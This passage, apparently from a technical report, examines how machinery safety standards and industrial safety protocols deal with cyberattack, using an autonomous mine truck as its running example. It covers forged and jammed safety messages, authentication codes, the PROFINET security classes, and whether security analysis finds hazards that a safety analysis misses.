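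Separating safety functions from other functions also helps. Lundteigen describes controllers with one processor for safety functions and another for everything else. Designers use these controllers to prove that ordinary functions cannot block or delay a safety function. In the truck, an attacker who had broken into the navigation software would then face another barrier before reaching the brakes. Configuration management, which IEC 62061 already requires, gives technicians a record of the approved software version. They can compare it with what the truck is running, but only if they have a trustworthy way to read the truck's memory.

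### What the standards require about attack

According to Kivelä and colleagues, an earlier edition of IEC 62061, in force in 2018, required designers to specify a function that prevents unauthorised modification of the safety-related control system. It also had rules to protect safety parameters that technicians set through software, such as a maximum speed, but it did not mention security directly.

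The 2021 edition added subclause 6.8, "Security aspects", which IEC lists among the changes as a "reference to requirements on security". The subclause takes up about a page at most, in a standard of well over a hundred pages. The standard's scope still excludes specific security measures.

Neither amendment to the 2021 edition changes the exclusion. The security changes in the 2024 amendment only update references, replacing the old Technical Report 63074 with the Technical Specification, and the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, with the 2022 edition. IEC's *Amendment 2* (2026) is five pages long, and its catalogue summary covers periodic testing, diagnostics and emergency-stop devices but does not mention security. The consolidated text that IEC published the same day, 20 March 2026, keeps the exclusion.

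ISO 13849-1 has changed in a similar way. The edition that Kivelä and colleagues examined required control over who could change safety application software and protection of parameters against unauthorised modification. The 2023 edition states that attacks can affect safety functions but leaves specific countermeasures to other documents. A designer can therefore calculate a performance level under ISO 13849-1, or a SIL under IEC 62061, without estimating how well the machine resists attack.

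The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-1 goes further, in three clauses that Kivelä and colleagues set out:

- Clause 1.2 requires analysts to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during the hazard and risk analysis, for all relevant phases of the system's life.
- Clause 7.4.2.3 recommends a security threat analysis if the hazard analysis identifies a security threat as reasonably foreseeable.
- Clause 7.5.2.2 recommends a vulnerability analysis if the analysts have identified threats, so that they can specify security requirements.

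The standard requires analysts to consider attack, but it only recommends threat and vulnerability analysis. Those clauses use "should", which marks a recommendation in IEC documents. For the precautions themselves, the standard refers readers to IEC 62443. The analysis also depends on what counts as reasonably foreseeable. A safety engineer with no security training might decide that nobody would attack a mine truck and end the analysis of attack there.

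IEC 61508-3 also requires the safety manual for a software component to describe any security measures the supplier has built into the component. This helps the integrator of the mine's trucks see what protection the component has, but it does not require the supplier to provide any.

These clauses may not apply directly to the truck's manufacturer. A manufacturer that follows IEC 62061 assesses hazards under ISO 12100. It uses IEC 61508 mainly for complex programmable components, whose design IEC 62061 does not cover, and it often buys these from a supplier. The supplier may know nothing about the junction where people work.

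The third edition of IEC 61508-1 still addresses attack only in its requirements for the hazard and risk analysis. The scope of the draft that IEC circulated in February 2025 went slightly further, describing protective measures as "essential" in all relevant phases if a security assessment had found a reasonably foreseeable risk. It still excluded the precautions needed to keep unauthorised people from damaging a safety system. The summary of the scope that accompanied the final vote omits the sentence about protective measures.

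IEC has not yet published the third edition, which it still listed as in development after the final vote. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. Part 2, on hardware, went through its final vote at the same time and, according to IEC, adds requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures. Better diagnostics may catch some clumsy attacks, but common-cause analysis will cover a shared password only if the analyst considers an attacker a possible cause.

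### What IEC TS 63074 adds

IEC 62061 refers machine makers to IEC TS 63074:2023 for security. That document selects the parts of IEC 62443 that matter to a safety-related control system and adds a security risk assessment to the safety work. The truck's designer would ask which vulnerabilities could stop the scanner, radio, logic or brakes from working properly, and would check indirect routes of attack, such as a navigation computer that shares a network with the brakes.

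The document then considers the seven foundational requirements of IEC 62443 and how each might affect the safety-related control system. In the mine they would cover questions like these:

| Foundational requirement | Example for the truck |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | Who is connecting to the brake controller? |
| Use control | May this person change the speed limit? |
| System integrity | Is the stopping logic still the approved version? |
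| Data confidentiality | Can an outsider read the controller's settings? |
| Restricted data flow | Can the office network send messages to the brakes? |
| Timely response to events | Will anybody notice and act on an intrusion? |
| Resource availability | Does the stopping function still work when the network is overloaded? |

The 2023 version added a chapter on protecting machines against corruption. Its topics include multi-factor authentication, network architecture, portable devices, wireless communication, remote access and attacks through a direct physical connection. Remote access and wireless communication are the most relevant to the mine, because the control room and several suppliers may all be able to connect to the trucks.

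The document also deals with some of the assumptions that attackers break. It covers verifying and maintaining countermeasures, and one annex lists events that should trigger a new security risk assessment. Another gives examples of how information can pass between the device supplier, the machine maker, the integrator and the user. If a radio supplier discovers a vulnerability, the mine needs to be told, and a PFH calculation includes no step for this.

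However, the IEC document leaves out security requirements for the design of the devices in a safety-related control system, so the maker of the truck's scanner needs another standard. It also leaves out the overall security strategy and attacks that affect only production or quality. Hardware tampering is excluded too, which matters in the mine because a disgruntled contractor might find it easier to rewire a truck than to attack it over the network.

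### Why the scope is so narrow

The scopes of IEC 61508-1 and IEC 62061 give no reason for this limit. Their references to other documents, such as IEC 62443 and IEC TR 63069, suggest that the committees intended a division of labour.

This division has good practical grounds. IEC 61508 serves many industries, and if each safety standard had its own security rules, those rules could soon contradict each other. Security advice also goes out of date quickly. The second edition of IEC 61508-1, published in 2010, is still current, but a list of approved countermeasures from that year would now be a poor guide. The committees were also right to keep attacks out of the PFH, because an invented attack rate would make the total look more precise than it is.

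That last argument does not justify leaving countermeasures optional. Nobody can calculate the probability of a programming mistake either, yet both standards require precautions against such mistakes and tie them to the SIL. The committees could have treated attack the same way by requiring a security process and referring to IEC 62443 for its contents. Draft EN 50742 moves toward this for machines sold in Europe. Until a standard or contract requires it, an assessor can confirm that the truck's stopping function meets SIL 3 without checking who else can send commands to its brakes.

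## Are safety messages between machines protected against forgery?

Industrial networks use safety protocols designed to catch accidental errors, such as damaged or late messages. The standards behind these protocols include nothing to stop an attacker who sends a correctly formed false message. A separate security layer has to provide that protection, and the compliance tests for at least one major protocol do not check whether one exists.

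### The black channel

When the scanner at the blind junction signals the truck by radio, the message may pass through access points, switches and software that were not developed to a safety standard. Brown (2024), in *Functional Safety and Communications*, describes two ways to handle such a link. In a white channel, every part of the link complies with IEC 61508, including the network equipment. In a black channel, only the devices at the two ends and their interfaces comply. The designer assumes that anything in between may fail and puts a safety layer at each end to detect the resulting errors.

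A black channel lets the mine use ordinary network equipment without a safety assessment. According to *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (Doebbert, Beuster and colleagues, 2022), it also suits radio because the designer does not need detailed knowledge of a signal that keeps changing. The rules for factory networks are in a separate standard, IEC 61784-3, but the third edition of IEC 61508 will include the black channel itself, according to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025).

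IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2024), the current text of IEC 61784-3, lists eight errors that a safety layer has to deal with. In the mine they might look like this:

| Error | Example at the junction | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged data | Interference changes "stop" to "go" | Checksum |
| Repetition | An old "tunnel clear" message arrives again | Sequence number |
| Wrong order | "Clear" and "stop" arrive in reverse | Sequence number |
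| Loss | "Stop" never arrives | Timeout and sequence number |
| Delay | "Stop" arrives after the truck has passed | Timeout |
| Insertion | An unexpected extra message arrives | Sequence number |
| Wrong address | The truck receives another truck's message | Address |
| Masquerade | A navigation message happens to look like a safety message | Address, sequence number and checksum |

IEC 61784-3 calls damaged data "corruption", which is a narrower meaning than the word has in machinery law.

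OPC UA Safety is a protocol of this type for exchanging safety data between controllers and machines, including those from different manufacturers. OPC Foundation's *OPC 10000-15* (2024), which IEC publishes as IEC 62541-15, specifies the protocol. It allows wireless links and lets machines join or leave while the system is running, so it is well suited to cooperating products. The truck's controller would send the scanner a numbered request, start a timer and wait for a matching reply. Only the truck needs a clock, so the two devices don't have to be synchronised.

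If a reply fails a check, the truck's safety layer discards it. If errors come too often, the layer replaces the scanner's data with fail-safe values, which are all zeros. The truck's designer therefore has to make sure that zero means "stop".

### How much of the failure budget communication may use

IEC 61784-3 recommends that communication account for no more than one percent of the PFH allowed for the safety function. At SIL 3, where the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, that leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one undetected error in about 114,000 years. The illustrative figure for the truck's radio link was also 10⁻⁹ per hour.

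Accounts differ on what the one percent covers. Doebbert, Beuster and colleagues apply it to the sum of all communication failures in the function. *Communication PFH*, an expert's answer on a PROFINET user forum (PS-cE, 2023), applies it to each connection separately. The difference is small for a single press, but if a truck's stopping function relied on ten neighbouring machines, the second reading would let the connections use ten percent of the budget.

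To estimate the PFH of a connection, OPC UA Safety multiplies the rate of transmission errors by the probability that an error passes the checks. OPC Foundation's *Constraints on the calculation of system characteristics* puts that probability at no more than 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. The safety layer limits the error rate by enforcing a minimum time between detected errors:

| Minimum time between errors | Highest SIL | Errors per hour | PFH of the connection | One percent of the SIL limit |
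|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | SIL 2 | 10 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 60 minutes | SIL 3 | 1 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 600 minutes | SIL 4 | 0.1 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

According to the OPC Foundation's *PFH and PFD values of a logical safety communication link*, if two errors occur less than the minimum time apart, the receiver switches to fail-safe values until an operator acknowledges the fault. A noisy link therefore stops the truck long before an undetected error becomes likely.

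### Why a checksum does not stop a forger

The sender calculates a short number, called a checksum, from the bits of the message and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. A 32-bit checksum has 2³² possible values, so a randomly scrambled message has roughly a one in 4.3 billion chance (2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰) of matching. The OPC Foundation's limit is slightly more cautious and comes from evaluating its checksum at every relevant message length.

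These figures apply only to accidental errors. The checksum formula is public and uses no secret, so an attacker who writes a false "tunnel clear" message can calculate the correct checksum just as the scanner does. If the address and sequence number are also right, the checks will not detect the forgery.

The standard's treatment of masquerade shows the same assumption. As Doebbert, Beuster and colleagues explain, the model assumes that an ordinary message imitates a safety message only by coincidence. Leaving out some optional checks, the rate of undetected masquerade is roughly

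R × 2^−(address bits) × 2^−(sequence bits) × 2^−(checksum bits)

R is the rate at which stray messages of this kind appear. The standard's default is one per thousand hours for each device. With a 16-bit address, an 8-bit sequence number and a 32-bit checksum, the result is 10⁻³ × 2⁻⁵⁶, or about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ per hour. If an attacker fills in all three fields correctly, every factor after R becomes 1, and R becomes the rate at which the attacker chooses to send messages.

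Some terms used in safety protocols can wrongly suggest protection against forgery. IEC 61784-3 lists "connection authentication" among its measures, and PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe the solution* describes using a codename to verify a message's "authenticity". In both cases, the receiver checks an identifier that shows where a message is supposed to come from. This check catches misdirected messages, but it does not prove who sent a message because the identifier is not secret.

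A message authentication code does provide such proof. The sender calculates it from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it with the same key. An attacker without the key has to guess. Doebbert, Merli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain*, calculated the odds for a radio system that allows three attempts before it rejects the sender:

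| Length of code | Chance that one of three guesses succeeds |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 in 22,000 |
| 24 bits | 1 in 5.6 million |
| 32 bits | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 64 bits | 1 in 6 × 10¹⁸ |

The 16-bit code fails a US government criterion that an attacker's chance of success within a minute be less than one in 100,000. Limiting the number of attempts also matters, because the system can send a message every 1.664 milliseconds. An attacker guessing at that speed without a limit would get past a 32-bit code after about 83 days on average.

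A 32-bit checksum and a 32-bit authentication code thus give similar-looking odds for different events. The authentication code does not help if the attacker steals the key or takes over the scanner. The message also needs a counter, because a recorded message still carries a valid code when someone resends it.

### OPC UA Safety and PROFIsafe

OPC UA Safety has no authentication code in its safety layer. The OPC Foundation states that the specification does not cover security or set requirements for it. In another version of this clause, apparently an earlier one, the wording is that the document "does not describe any measures which will lower the risk of malevolent attacks" (OPC Foundation). Both versions call for a threat and risk analysis of the finished application under IEC 62443, which leaves that work to whoever connects the machines.

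The underlying layer, ordinary OPC UA, offers authentication and encryption. If the integrator switches them on and manages the keys properly, an outsider on the network cannot easily forge a safety message. The safety layer is designed for a network that may introduce faults, but compliance tests for OPC UA Safety leave out security, on the assumption that the underlying mechanisms provide enough of it. An attacker who controls a gateway where the encryption ends could still alter a message before it reaches the safety layer.

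OPC UA Safety leaves security to other documents, as IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 do. The 2021 edition of IEC 61784-3 replaced the contents of the security subclause with a reference to IEC 62443. Brown tells designers to include failures caused by attacks when they list the ways a communication system can fail. He adds that many designers select a system without understanding its failure modes.

PROFIsafe, a widely used safety protocol that usually runs over the industrial network PROFINET, checks a consecutive number, a timeout, a codename and a checksum. Åkerberg (2009), in *On Security in Safety-Critical Process Control*, found that an attacker could take control of safety-critical devices on such a network with false safety data that passed every check. A longer checksum would not have helped, since the attacker could calculate that too.

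An attacker first needs access to the network, which is difficult to get in a well-run plant. But Åkerberg pointed out that process plants relied on firewalls at the edge of their networks, and that nothing else protected safety messages if somebody got through. He proposed adding security modules to PROFINET and PROFIsafe.

PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, the organisation behind both, has since specified security for PROFINET in three classes. Walz, Niemann and colleagues (2023), in *PROFINET Security*, explain how they differ:

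- Class 1 improves the configuration of devices and requires manufacturers to sign their device description files, but it does not protect messages on the network with cryptography.
- Class 2 makes devices prove their identity to each other with certificates, and protects the integrity of their messages.
- Class 3 also encrypts the regular real-time messages and alarms.

A machine with only Class 1 therefore remains open to forged messages. A PROFINET connection may run for years without a break, but devices in the upper classes have to replace their keys from time to time. Office networks rarely face this problem. In the PROFINET design, both sides prepare the new key in advance and coordinate the switch through a field in their regular messages, so communication never pauses.

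Walz and colleagues, who helped write the specification, found no publicly available implementations in 2023. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *Cybersecurity in Industrial Communication Systems* describes a field test in which suppliers test secure devices together, with results due by the end of 2026. The organization's trial software for testing PROFINET security is not yet valid for official certification.

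### Authentication in IO-Link Wireless Safety

IO-Link Wireless connects sensors and actuators by radio over roughly 10 to 20 metres, which suits a factory cell better than a mine. Its original specification had no security measures. A group at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg has developed a safety version, IO-Link Wireless Safety, with a checksum to detect accidental errors and an authentication code to detect forgeries.

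Beuster, Cammin and colleagues (2024), in *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop*, used it for an emergency stop that a worker can carry between cells. A message from the device has room for 28 bytes. The authentication code takes four, the checksum another four, and the address and counter one each, which leaves 18 bytes for data, ample for an emergency stop. In the other direction, four devices may have to share a 64-byte message. Each then gets 16 bytes, and the checks use at least 10 of them, leaving at most six for data. An eight-byte authentication code would leave at most two.

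Beuster and colleagues also measured delay, using a shielded test setup that imitated different signal strengths. With a strong signal, adding the safety version raised the average time to establish a connection from 0.450 to 0.475 seconds. Handover between cells also took about 25 milliseconds longer. The extra 25 milliseconds comes from exchanging safety parameters at the start of a connection, so it does not measure how much encryption slows each message.

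Handover is the bigger problem for moving machines. At the weakest signal the researchers considered usable, 99 percent of handovers finished within 0.95 seconds. A truck travelling at 20 km/h would cover more than five metres in that time. Beuster and colleagues suggest triggering the handover at a safe place or moment, or fitting a device with two radios.

Encryption also complicates the checksum calculation. The usual model assumes that interference flips bits at random, and IEC 61784-3 sets the error rate at one bit in a hundred unless the designer can prove a lower one. This model doesn't hold for some forms of encryption, where a small error in transit can produce a completely different message after decryption. The Hamburg group's solution is to design for the worst case, in which half the bits are wrong and the message is effectively random. The OPC Foundation's evaluation of its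 checksum also covers this case. Designers of older protocols may not have checked it, so adding encryption to an existing safety link could invalidate its PFH even though it makes forgery harder.

### Blocked messages and forced stops

An attacker who cannot forge a message may still be able to block one. Safety devices send messages continuously so that an interruption can be detected. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (Melnyk, Tesfay and colleagues, 2018) gives a cycle of 4 to 8 milliseconds for portable control panels. If no message arrives within a set period, typically less than 30 milliseconds, the machine makes an emergency stop. A truck at 20 km/h would travel about 17 centimetres in 30 milliseconds before it began to brake.

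In their security analysis of IO-Link Wireless, Doebbert, Merli and colleagues rated jamming and flooding as having no effect on safety, because the devices enter a safe state. They expected attackers who want to disrupt production to choose these methods, which are easier than forging a message. No change to the protocol can prevent jamming, so they recommended a separate receiver that detects it and raises an alarm.

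Their rating is reasonable for a press or a truck on its own, but it depends on stopping being harmless and a stopped machine being safe, neither of which is certain in a moving group. Suppose an empty truck and a loaded one travel at 20 km/h, four metres apart, and a jammer makes both brake at the same moment. If the empty truck in front slows at 3 m/s², it stops in 5.1 metres. If the loaded truck behind slows at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 10.3 metres and hits the truck in front. A jammer that reaches only the front truck would make this worse, because the rear truck would start braking later.

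These figures are illustrative, and none of the recorded attacks described earlier caused a collision like this. A careful designer would keep the trucks farther apart or make the front truck brake more gently. But wider spacing loses some of the benefit of cooperation, and gentler braking is dangerous if the signal disappeared because of a real emergency. Stopping in the wrong place can also be hazardous, for example if a truck blocks the only way out of a tunnel during a fire.

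One alternative is to respond in stages. *Jiao* (2026), a design for robot control software, raises a warning after a brief communication error and moves through restricted modes to a safe stop only if the failure continues. A truck could likewise slow down and increase its distance before stopping. Meanwhile, it would be moving without current scanner data, so it would need its own sensors to detect people.

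Defences against forgery can also make it easier for an attacker to force a stop. The IO-Link Wireless design rejects a device after three wrong authentication codes until somebody reconfigures it, which prevents guessing but lets an attacker shut down a link with a few bad messages. OPC UA Safety has a similar weakness at SIL 3, where two detected errors within an hour are enough to hold a truck in place until an operator acknowledges the fault.

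## Does a security analysis find hazards that a safety analysis misses?

A security analysis finds dangers that an ordinary safety analysis misses. Most of the recorded ones are new causes of known hazards. Hänninen and colleagues also reported new hazards in the mine they analysed, but the committee that drafted EN 50742 wrote that security weaknesses cannot create new hazards. Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "hazard". The rest is hard to settle because hardly anyone has counted what the extra analysis adds.

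### How the mine study worked

Researchers have proposed ways of merging safety and security work since the early 1990s. According to Hänninen and colleagues, the more ambitious proposals can conflict with steps that the safety standards prescribe, so companies cannot use them until a committee changes the standard. They therefore kept the procedure of IEC 62061 and changed its inputs, using IEC 62443 for security. Their article appeared online in 2018, but Lisova and colleagues, who include three of its four authors, date it to March 2016.

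Hänninen and colleagues started with the system definition, which sets out what the product does, where it operates and what connects to it. They kept the usual failures and predictable misuse, and added the people who might interfere on purpose and the routes they might use. Their checklist of people includes staff, subcontractors, competitors, litigants, journalists and terrorists. The routes include sensors, maintenance and upgrade ports, USB devices, printers and cloud services. They also included tampering during development and testing, so the scope would cover a subcontractor who plants code in a brake controller before delivery. They did not expect safety engineers to know all this and recommended that several teams write the definition together.

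Lisova and colleagues later sorted the interfaces into seven classes, from those nobody can tamper with to long-distance wireless links. The class indicates how many machines one attacker can affect. An attacker who has to plug a cable into a truck affects that one truck, while one on a typical local network could reach up to 254 devices.

In the second step, the hazard analysis, the team assumed that a failure could come from a malicious person as well as from the system itself. For the truck, an analyst would now ask not only what happens if a brake valve sticks, but also what happens if somebody sends a command to keep it open.

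Next, they rated every hazard on the IEC 62061 scale, including those that depended on an attacker. This kept the work within the standard and let them rank all the hazards together. They also advised re-rating hazards copied from earlier projects, because a wider system definition can change the score. Scoring the likelihood of an attack is the weak point of any SIL rating for a malicious act, and they did not explain how they did it.

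Finally, they chose protective measures from either standard and recommended recording where each hazard came from, so that the measure fits the origin. The record has three categories: hazards found from a pure safety perspective, those found from a security perspective that affect safety, and those found by the extended safety analysis. A worn brake valve needs a measure from the safety standard, while a stolen maintenance password needs one from the security standard. The difference between the last two categories is unclear, and the article gives no example of either. Even when a measure comes from the security standard, the developer must follow the development steps in the safety standard to get the product certified.

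### How much the result proves

Hänninen and colleagues reported finding new safety hazards "quite easily", along with additional ways for the system to enter a hazardous state. An analysis with the usual IEC 62061 scope had missed them because their root causes "were not considered to be failures".

This is plausible, but the article does not count the new hazards or describe any of them, so a reader cannot tell whether they were forged stop commands or something more surprising. The team did only a preliminary analysis of one system, which was still in development, so there was no operating experience to compare it with. The researchers who proposed the method also tested it, and they mention no independent team.

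Attackers may not account for all of the difference either. The extended analysis also covered accidental misuse, which already belongs in a safety analysis if it is predictable. If the ordinary analysis considered each vehicle alone, as is usual in the industry, the team may have found some of the new hazards only because it looked at the vehicles together. The extended analysis was also a second look at the same system, which tends to turn up hazards that the first look missed.

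Two studies that did not involve security show how many hazards a second analysis can add. In *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), a safety analyst and robotics experts first listed a robot's hazards in a workshop. The analyst then applied a more systematic method, based on diagrams of how people would use the robot, and found all the earlier hazards plus some new ones, including that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024), an AI-based process identified 20 percent more hazards on average than safety engineers working by hand. Extra hazards are not necessarily important, but if a security analysis added 20 percent to the mine's list, that increase would have to be compared with the increases in studies like these.

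Hänninen and colleagues also believed that a manufacturer could now certify a system like the mine's under IEC 62061 with security threats taken into account. They argued that the method fits the standard's process, but they did not present it to a certifier, who might have accepted the process and still questioned the SIL ratings for attacks.

### Can a vulnerability create a hazard?

The introduction to the December 2025 draft of EN 50742 contains the sentence "Vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards." The brief justification is that the manufacturer first identifies all potential hazards under ISO 12100. Someone who exploits a vulnerability can then run the machine outside its safe limits or weaken a safety function, but the resulting hazards are already on the manufacturer's list.

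The sentence is not a requirement, but a manufacturer who accepts it can skip a fresh search for hazards and check only whether an attacker could defeat the protection against the known ones. Kivelä and colleagues took a similar view when they described intrusions as possible triggers for safety hazards. Malm and colleagues, citing ISO/TR 22100-4, also expect attackers to target mainly safeguards, such as the truck's scanner and brakes, and only rarely features that the designer made inherently safe.

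ISO 12100 defines a hazard as a source of harm, but some engineers use the word differently. Lisova and colleagues list "unintended acceleration", a vehicle behaviour, as a hazard. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows for both meanings by dividing hazards into inherent or physical ones and functional ones. Hänninen and colleagues use the word even more broadly, since their hazards can lead to "significant financial losses" as well as accidents. Under that definition, a night of lost production in the mine might count as a new hazard even if nobody was in danger.

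#### A new source of harm

The draft would be wrong in the strictest sense if an attack could turn something harmless into a source of harm. The best candidate is a vehicle battery. Adach's *A Hybrid Ontology for Identifying Safety Hazards and Security Threats* describes a scenario at a quarry with autonomous electric vehicles. An attacker feeds false data to a battery management system, and the battery overheats and explodes, injuring an operator.

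Suppose the same thing happened to an electric truck in the mine. If the manufacturer had left the battery off its hazard list, a security analysis would add it. But the energy was in the battery before the attack, and a faulty charger could release it too. ISO 12100 covers hazards that appear only unexpectedly, including explosions, so a competent safety analysis should already include the battery. The draft is therefore right about the truck. Hänninen and colleagues could still be right that a hazard was new to the analysts, because hazard lists are often incomplete.

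#### A new cause of a known hazard

For example, the forged "tunnel clear" message at the blind junction, which makes a truck drive on towards a surveyor, is a new cause of a known hazard. The safety analysis had already listed both the moving truck, which is a hazard in the physical sense, and its failure to stop for a person, which is a hazard in the functional sense.

The mine study's other finding, that there are additional ways to reach a hazardous state, holds up well here. It may be the more useful half of the result, because the remedy depends on the cause. For example, an authentication code could stop the forged message, but a more dependable scanner would not.

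Some attacks are harder to classify. An attacker who rewrites the navigation software could make a truck steer towards a person its scanner has detected, which an ordinary fault is unlikely to do. One analyst may treat this as a new cause of a hazard already listed, "steers incorrectly", while another may add "pursues people" as a separate hazard. The number of functional hazards therefore depends partly on how finely the analyst divides them.

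#### A new combination across several machines

Suppose the mine closes a tunnel to people while trucks are hauling. The trucks may then drive faster with their person detection switched off, because dust would keep triggering it. A gate at the entrance lets people in only when its controller lists the tunnel as free of trucks. An attacker changes two database entries, and now the trucks treat the tunnel as closed to people while the gate treats it as free of trucks. A surveyor walks in and meets a truck driving at full speed, even though every truck and gate has worked as its manufacturer intended.

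Independent mistakes would almost never cause this. If each wrong entry occurred by accident once in ten years and lasted an hour, the rate at which the two overlapped would be

2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × (1 / 8,760) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year

or about once in 440,000 years. A safety analyst could reasonably ignore such a coincidence, but an attacker with access to both systems could arrange it in one night.

The draft's sentence is true under the ISO 12100 definition, because the moving truck is still the source of harm. It is not true if a hazard can also be a dangerous state of the whole system, such as "people and fast trucks admitted to the same tunnel". The truck's manufacturer would not have listed that state because it assumed an empty tunnel, and the gate's manufacturer had no reason to think about truck speeds. Under this broader definition, Hänninen and colleagues could well have found new hazards.

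A security analysis gives engineers another reason to take unlikely combinations of changes seriously. But a safety engineer who analysed the whole mine might have found this hazard without considering attackers, since a single faulty database update could make both changes. Adach reports that an earlier safety analysis of the quarry had already identified hazards from interactions between machines.

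The draft's sentence is therefore defensible but risky as a working rule. A manufacturer who relies on it needs a complete hazard list and should recheck hazards that earlier analysts dismissed as too unlikely. Those hazards may have no safety function, so a check of the safety functions alone would miss them. The defrosting of the French supermarkets' refrigerators showed that an attacker may not need to defeat a safeguard.

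### What later studies counted

Later studies mostly support the narrower claim that security analysis finds new causes and combinations. Few report counts, and those that do usually count threats or deviations rather than hazards.

Lisova and colleagues compared safety and security analyses of an electronic accelerator, which replaces the cable between a car's pedal and its throttle. They began with four hazards: unintended acceleration, unintended deceleration, failure to accelerate and failure to decelerate. They then considered attackers, including a mechanic who loads altered software, but kept the same four hazards. They wrote that attacks could in principle lead to new hazards, but that this system was too simple for the analysis to need any. Because they chose at the start not to add hazards, the comparison provides little evidence about larger systems.

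The rating of the one hazard they examined did change. They first judged unintended acceleration on a motorway to be easy to control, because the driver could brake, use the clutch or switch off the engine. But an attacker might disable the brakes beforehand, so they then assumed the worst level of control. On the car industry's scale from A to D, this raised the hazard from B to D and lowered the tolerable failure rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per hour. They also wanted a severity grade above the existing maximum, because one remote attack could affect many cars.

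The clearest count comes from a study of a dam, which is quite different from machinery. In *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026) studied the controls of a gate that releases water when a reservoir gets too full. In HAZOP, analysts apply words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each signal or setting and ask what would happen. For five of these, they found 18 deviations with accidental causes. They then reworked two of the 18 with an attacker as the cause, which added no new deviations.

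In Frempong-Kore and colleagues' example, an attacker sends the controller a false low water level, so the gate stays shut while the reservoir rises, and also blocks the alarms. The ordinary analysis listed both deviations but did not cover somebody causing them together. It also relied on redundant level sensors, which one intruder could falsify if the sensors shared a network. They write that the same pattern holds for all 18 deviations, though they show only two in detail. As in the tunnel example, the individual failures were familiar, but the safeguards depended on those failures being independent.

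Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, worked on a three-metre scale model of an autonomous ship. They started from STPA, a safety method that looks for commands that would be dangerous if given, withheld or badly timed, together with its security extension. They then tried five techniques for finding threats and counted what each one added to the security extension:

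| Technique | What the analyst examines | Extra threats |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow diagram | Data passing between components | 5 |
| Misuse cases | Ways to abuse the ship's functions | 2 |
| Attack tree | Steps towards an attacker's goal | 1 |
| Business process model | The operation of the onboard computer | 1 |
| Socio-technical model | Who depends on whom for services and information | 0 |

Adding these figures together could count some threats twice, because the first two techniques both turned up problems with encryption. Not every threat endangers people. For example, the business process model revealed that a malicious operator could install a keylogger and steal information about the ship's cargo and movements.

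The team also did the security analysis before the safety analysis and concluded that this order identifies more safety risks. They cite four communication needs, such as encrypted messages between the remote control and the onboard computer. Interference with any of these could lead to an unsafe command and so to an accident, but Torkildson and colleagues report no addition to the six kinds of loss they started with, which included collision and fire. They also knew the ship from an earlier analysis so, as in the mine study, they may have found more risks because they were looking a second time.

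The choice of method can determine whether a security analysis finds new hazards. In a doctoral thesis, Steiner added attacks to fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In all the example analyses, the extended trees included causes that the traditional trees lacked, and some failures could result from attacks alone. But an analyst has to choose the unwanted event before drawing the tree, so a fault tree can show new causes of that event but is a poor tool for discovering a hazard nobody has thought of.

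Malm and colleagues asked whether merging safety and security analyses would find more risks. They drew on standards, earlier research and discussions with companies, including makers of mobile machines, but did not run a comparison or count hazards. They recommended keeping the analyses separate, with the two teams cooperating to identify risks, partly because a team that focuses on one subject may find more weaknesses in it. They thought that discussion between safety and security analysts could reveal the risks between the two subjects, whether or not the analyses were merged.

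Comparisons between methods that combine safety and security analysis do not show whether a security analysis finds hazards that a safety analysis misses. Torkildson and Glomsrud (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, compared the hazards that three methods identified, but all three already included security. Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues (2021) noted in *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* that even studies of this kind are scarce.

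A fair test in the mine would give two teams the same system definition, initial hazard list and number of hours. One team would do a second safety analysis and the other a security analysis. Someone who did not know which team had made each finding would then sort the findings into sources of harm, causes and combinations. None of the studies described here had such a control, so the share of the mine's new hazards that came from thinking about attackers is unknown.

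## Where do security standards lack the rigour of safety standards?

Security standards are weakest at measuring results. To claim SIL 3, a manufacturer has to show that a safety function will fail dangerously less often than about once in 1,100 years, while to claim security level 3, it has to show that a product has certain features. Security standards also let each organisation decide how much risk to people it will accept, and they are less strict about who checks the work. Committees could fix some of these weaknesses, but the lack of a failure rate is easier to excuse because attackers change their methods.

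### How IEC 62443 works

The work begins with a risk assessment under part 3-2, which has five tasks: defining the system, dividing it into zones and conduits, assessing the risk of each, setting a target security level for each, and documenting the resulting requirements (IEC, 2020).

A zone of equipment can be physical, such as a locked cabinet, or logical, such as one section of a network. Each item belongs to exactly one zone, and the analyst must identify all the zone's connections. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, gives the example of two safety zones joined by an encrypted channel. The conduit consists of the gateways at both ends and the connection between them, whatever network it runs over. If the two zones have different requirements, the conduit also needs a measure such as a filter or a one-way link. Part 3-2 also requires safety-related equipment to have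 its own zones. If the analyst cannot separate it from other equipment, the whole zone counts as safety-related.

The target level describes the attacker that the zone or conduit must withstand:

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 0 | No protection required | – | – | – |
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental violation | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Simple | Few | Generic | Low |
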